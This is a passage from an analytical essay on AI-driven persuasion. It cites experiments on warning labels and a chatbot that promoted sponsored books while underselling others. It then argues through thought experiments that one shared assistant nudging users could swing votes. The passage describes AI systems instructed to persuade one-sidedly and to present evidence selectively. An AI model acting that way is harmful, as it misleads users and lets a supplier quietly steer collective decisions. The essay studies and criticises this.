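The labels that failed to make AI-written messages less persuasive did not reveal that anyone had selected the evidence. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that someone can instruct a model to persuade, and that the model may present information selectively and emphasize one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48 percent. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference.

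This fits the calculation fairly well. Someone who learns that the evidence is selected should change her view less, but she can't work out how much less without knowing what is missing. The warning may also have made people discount good points they would have accepted from a balanced source. The experiments didn't include a balanced source, so they can't show whether people became more discerning or only more stubborn.

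Warnings helped less when people were choosing books. When Salvi and colleagues told readers that the chatbot would promote some titles, and labelled those titles as sponsored, 55.5 percent still chose one. That was not significantly below the 61.2 percent who did so without the warning and labels. Readers may have noticed the labels without realizing that the chatbot was also underselling the other books.

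### One adviser for everybody

Suppose a thousand lawyers are wondering whether to move to the coast, and the same ten considerations apply to all of them. If each asks a different friend, and each friend mentions five at random, about a hundred lawyers will end up at 8 to 1 or more in favour of moving and about a hundred at 8 to 1 or more against. Their mistakes roughly cancel out. They can also learn what they missed by comparing notes, because two lawyers will have heard 7.5 of the ten considerations between them on average, and four more than nine.

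If all thousand lawyers ask one assistant that always gives the same five favourable points, they all end up at 97 percent. Comparing notes then adds nothing, and it may make things worse, because each lawyer may take the others' agreement as independent support. The shared adviser weakens the habit of talking things over that Doris relies on, and this loss wouldn't show up in the transcript of any single conversation. But the loss comes from everyone relying on one source, not from design. A textbook used by the whole profession would have the same effect if the printer had accidentally left out the unfavourable half.

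Voters as a group can also lose some of their power to govern themselves, and this loss does depend on a designer. Imagine an assistant that raises each user's chance of voting for a measure from 50 to 51 percent. No user could show that it had changed her vote, and by Garnett's variables she is hardly subject to anyone's will. But with ten million voters, the measure would win by about 200,000 votes instead of tying. An accidental bias in the assistant could swing the vote equally far, but nobody would have chosen the direction. If the supplier chose it, the supplier in effect decided the vote, even though each voter lost almost nothing individually.

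The 2026 study of expert persuaders raises a similar worry. Even if both sides of a dispute could use the best models, the companies that supply those models could bias the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

None of these experiments tested influence on this scale. Participants talked to a model alone, for a few minutes, because researchers paid them to. Outside a study, most people may not have a long political argument with a chatbot, and rival systems with different leanings would restore some of the variety that the thousand lawyers lost. But people return to the same assistant repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether its effects build up or keep fading.

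Some people would defend this kind of influence when the adviser means well. Breakey discusses Stephen John's argument that climate scientists should not be open about all their working methods, because the public has a naive picture of science and would lose trust in sound results. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that the deception would deepen distrust if it came out. Mistakes are also harder to catch when all the experts leave out the same facts. If Anna misjudges what Bob can safely hear, he may meet somebody else who knows the facts she left out. But if all the experts are mistaken about what the omitted facts show, hardly anyone outside the field will be able to notice.
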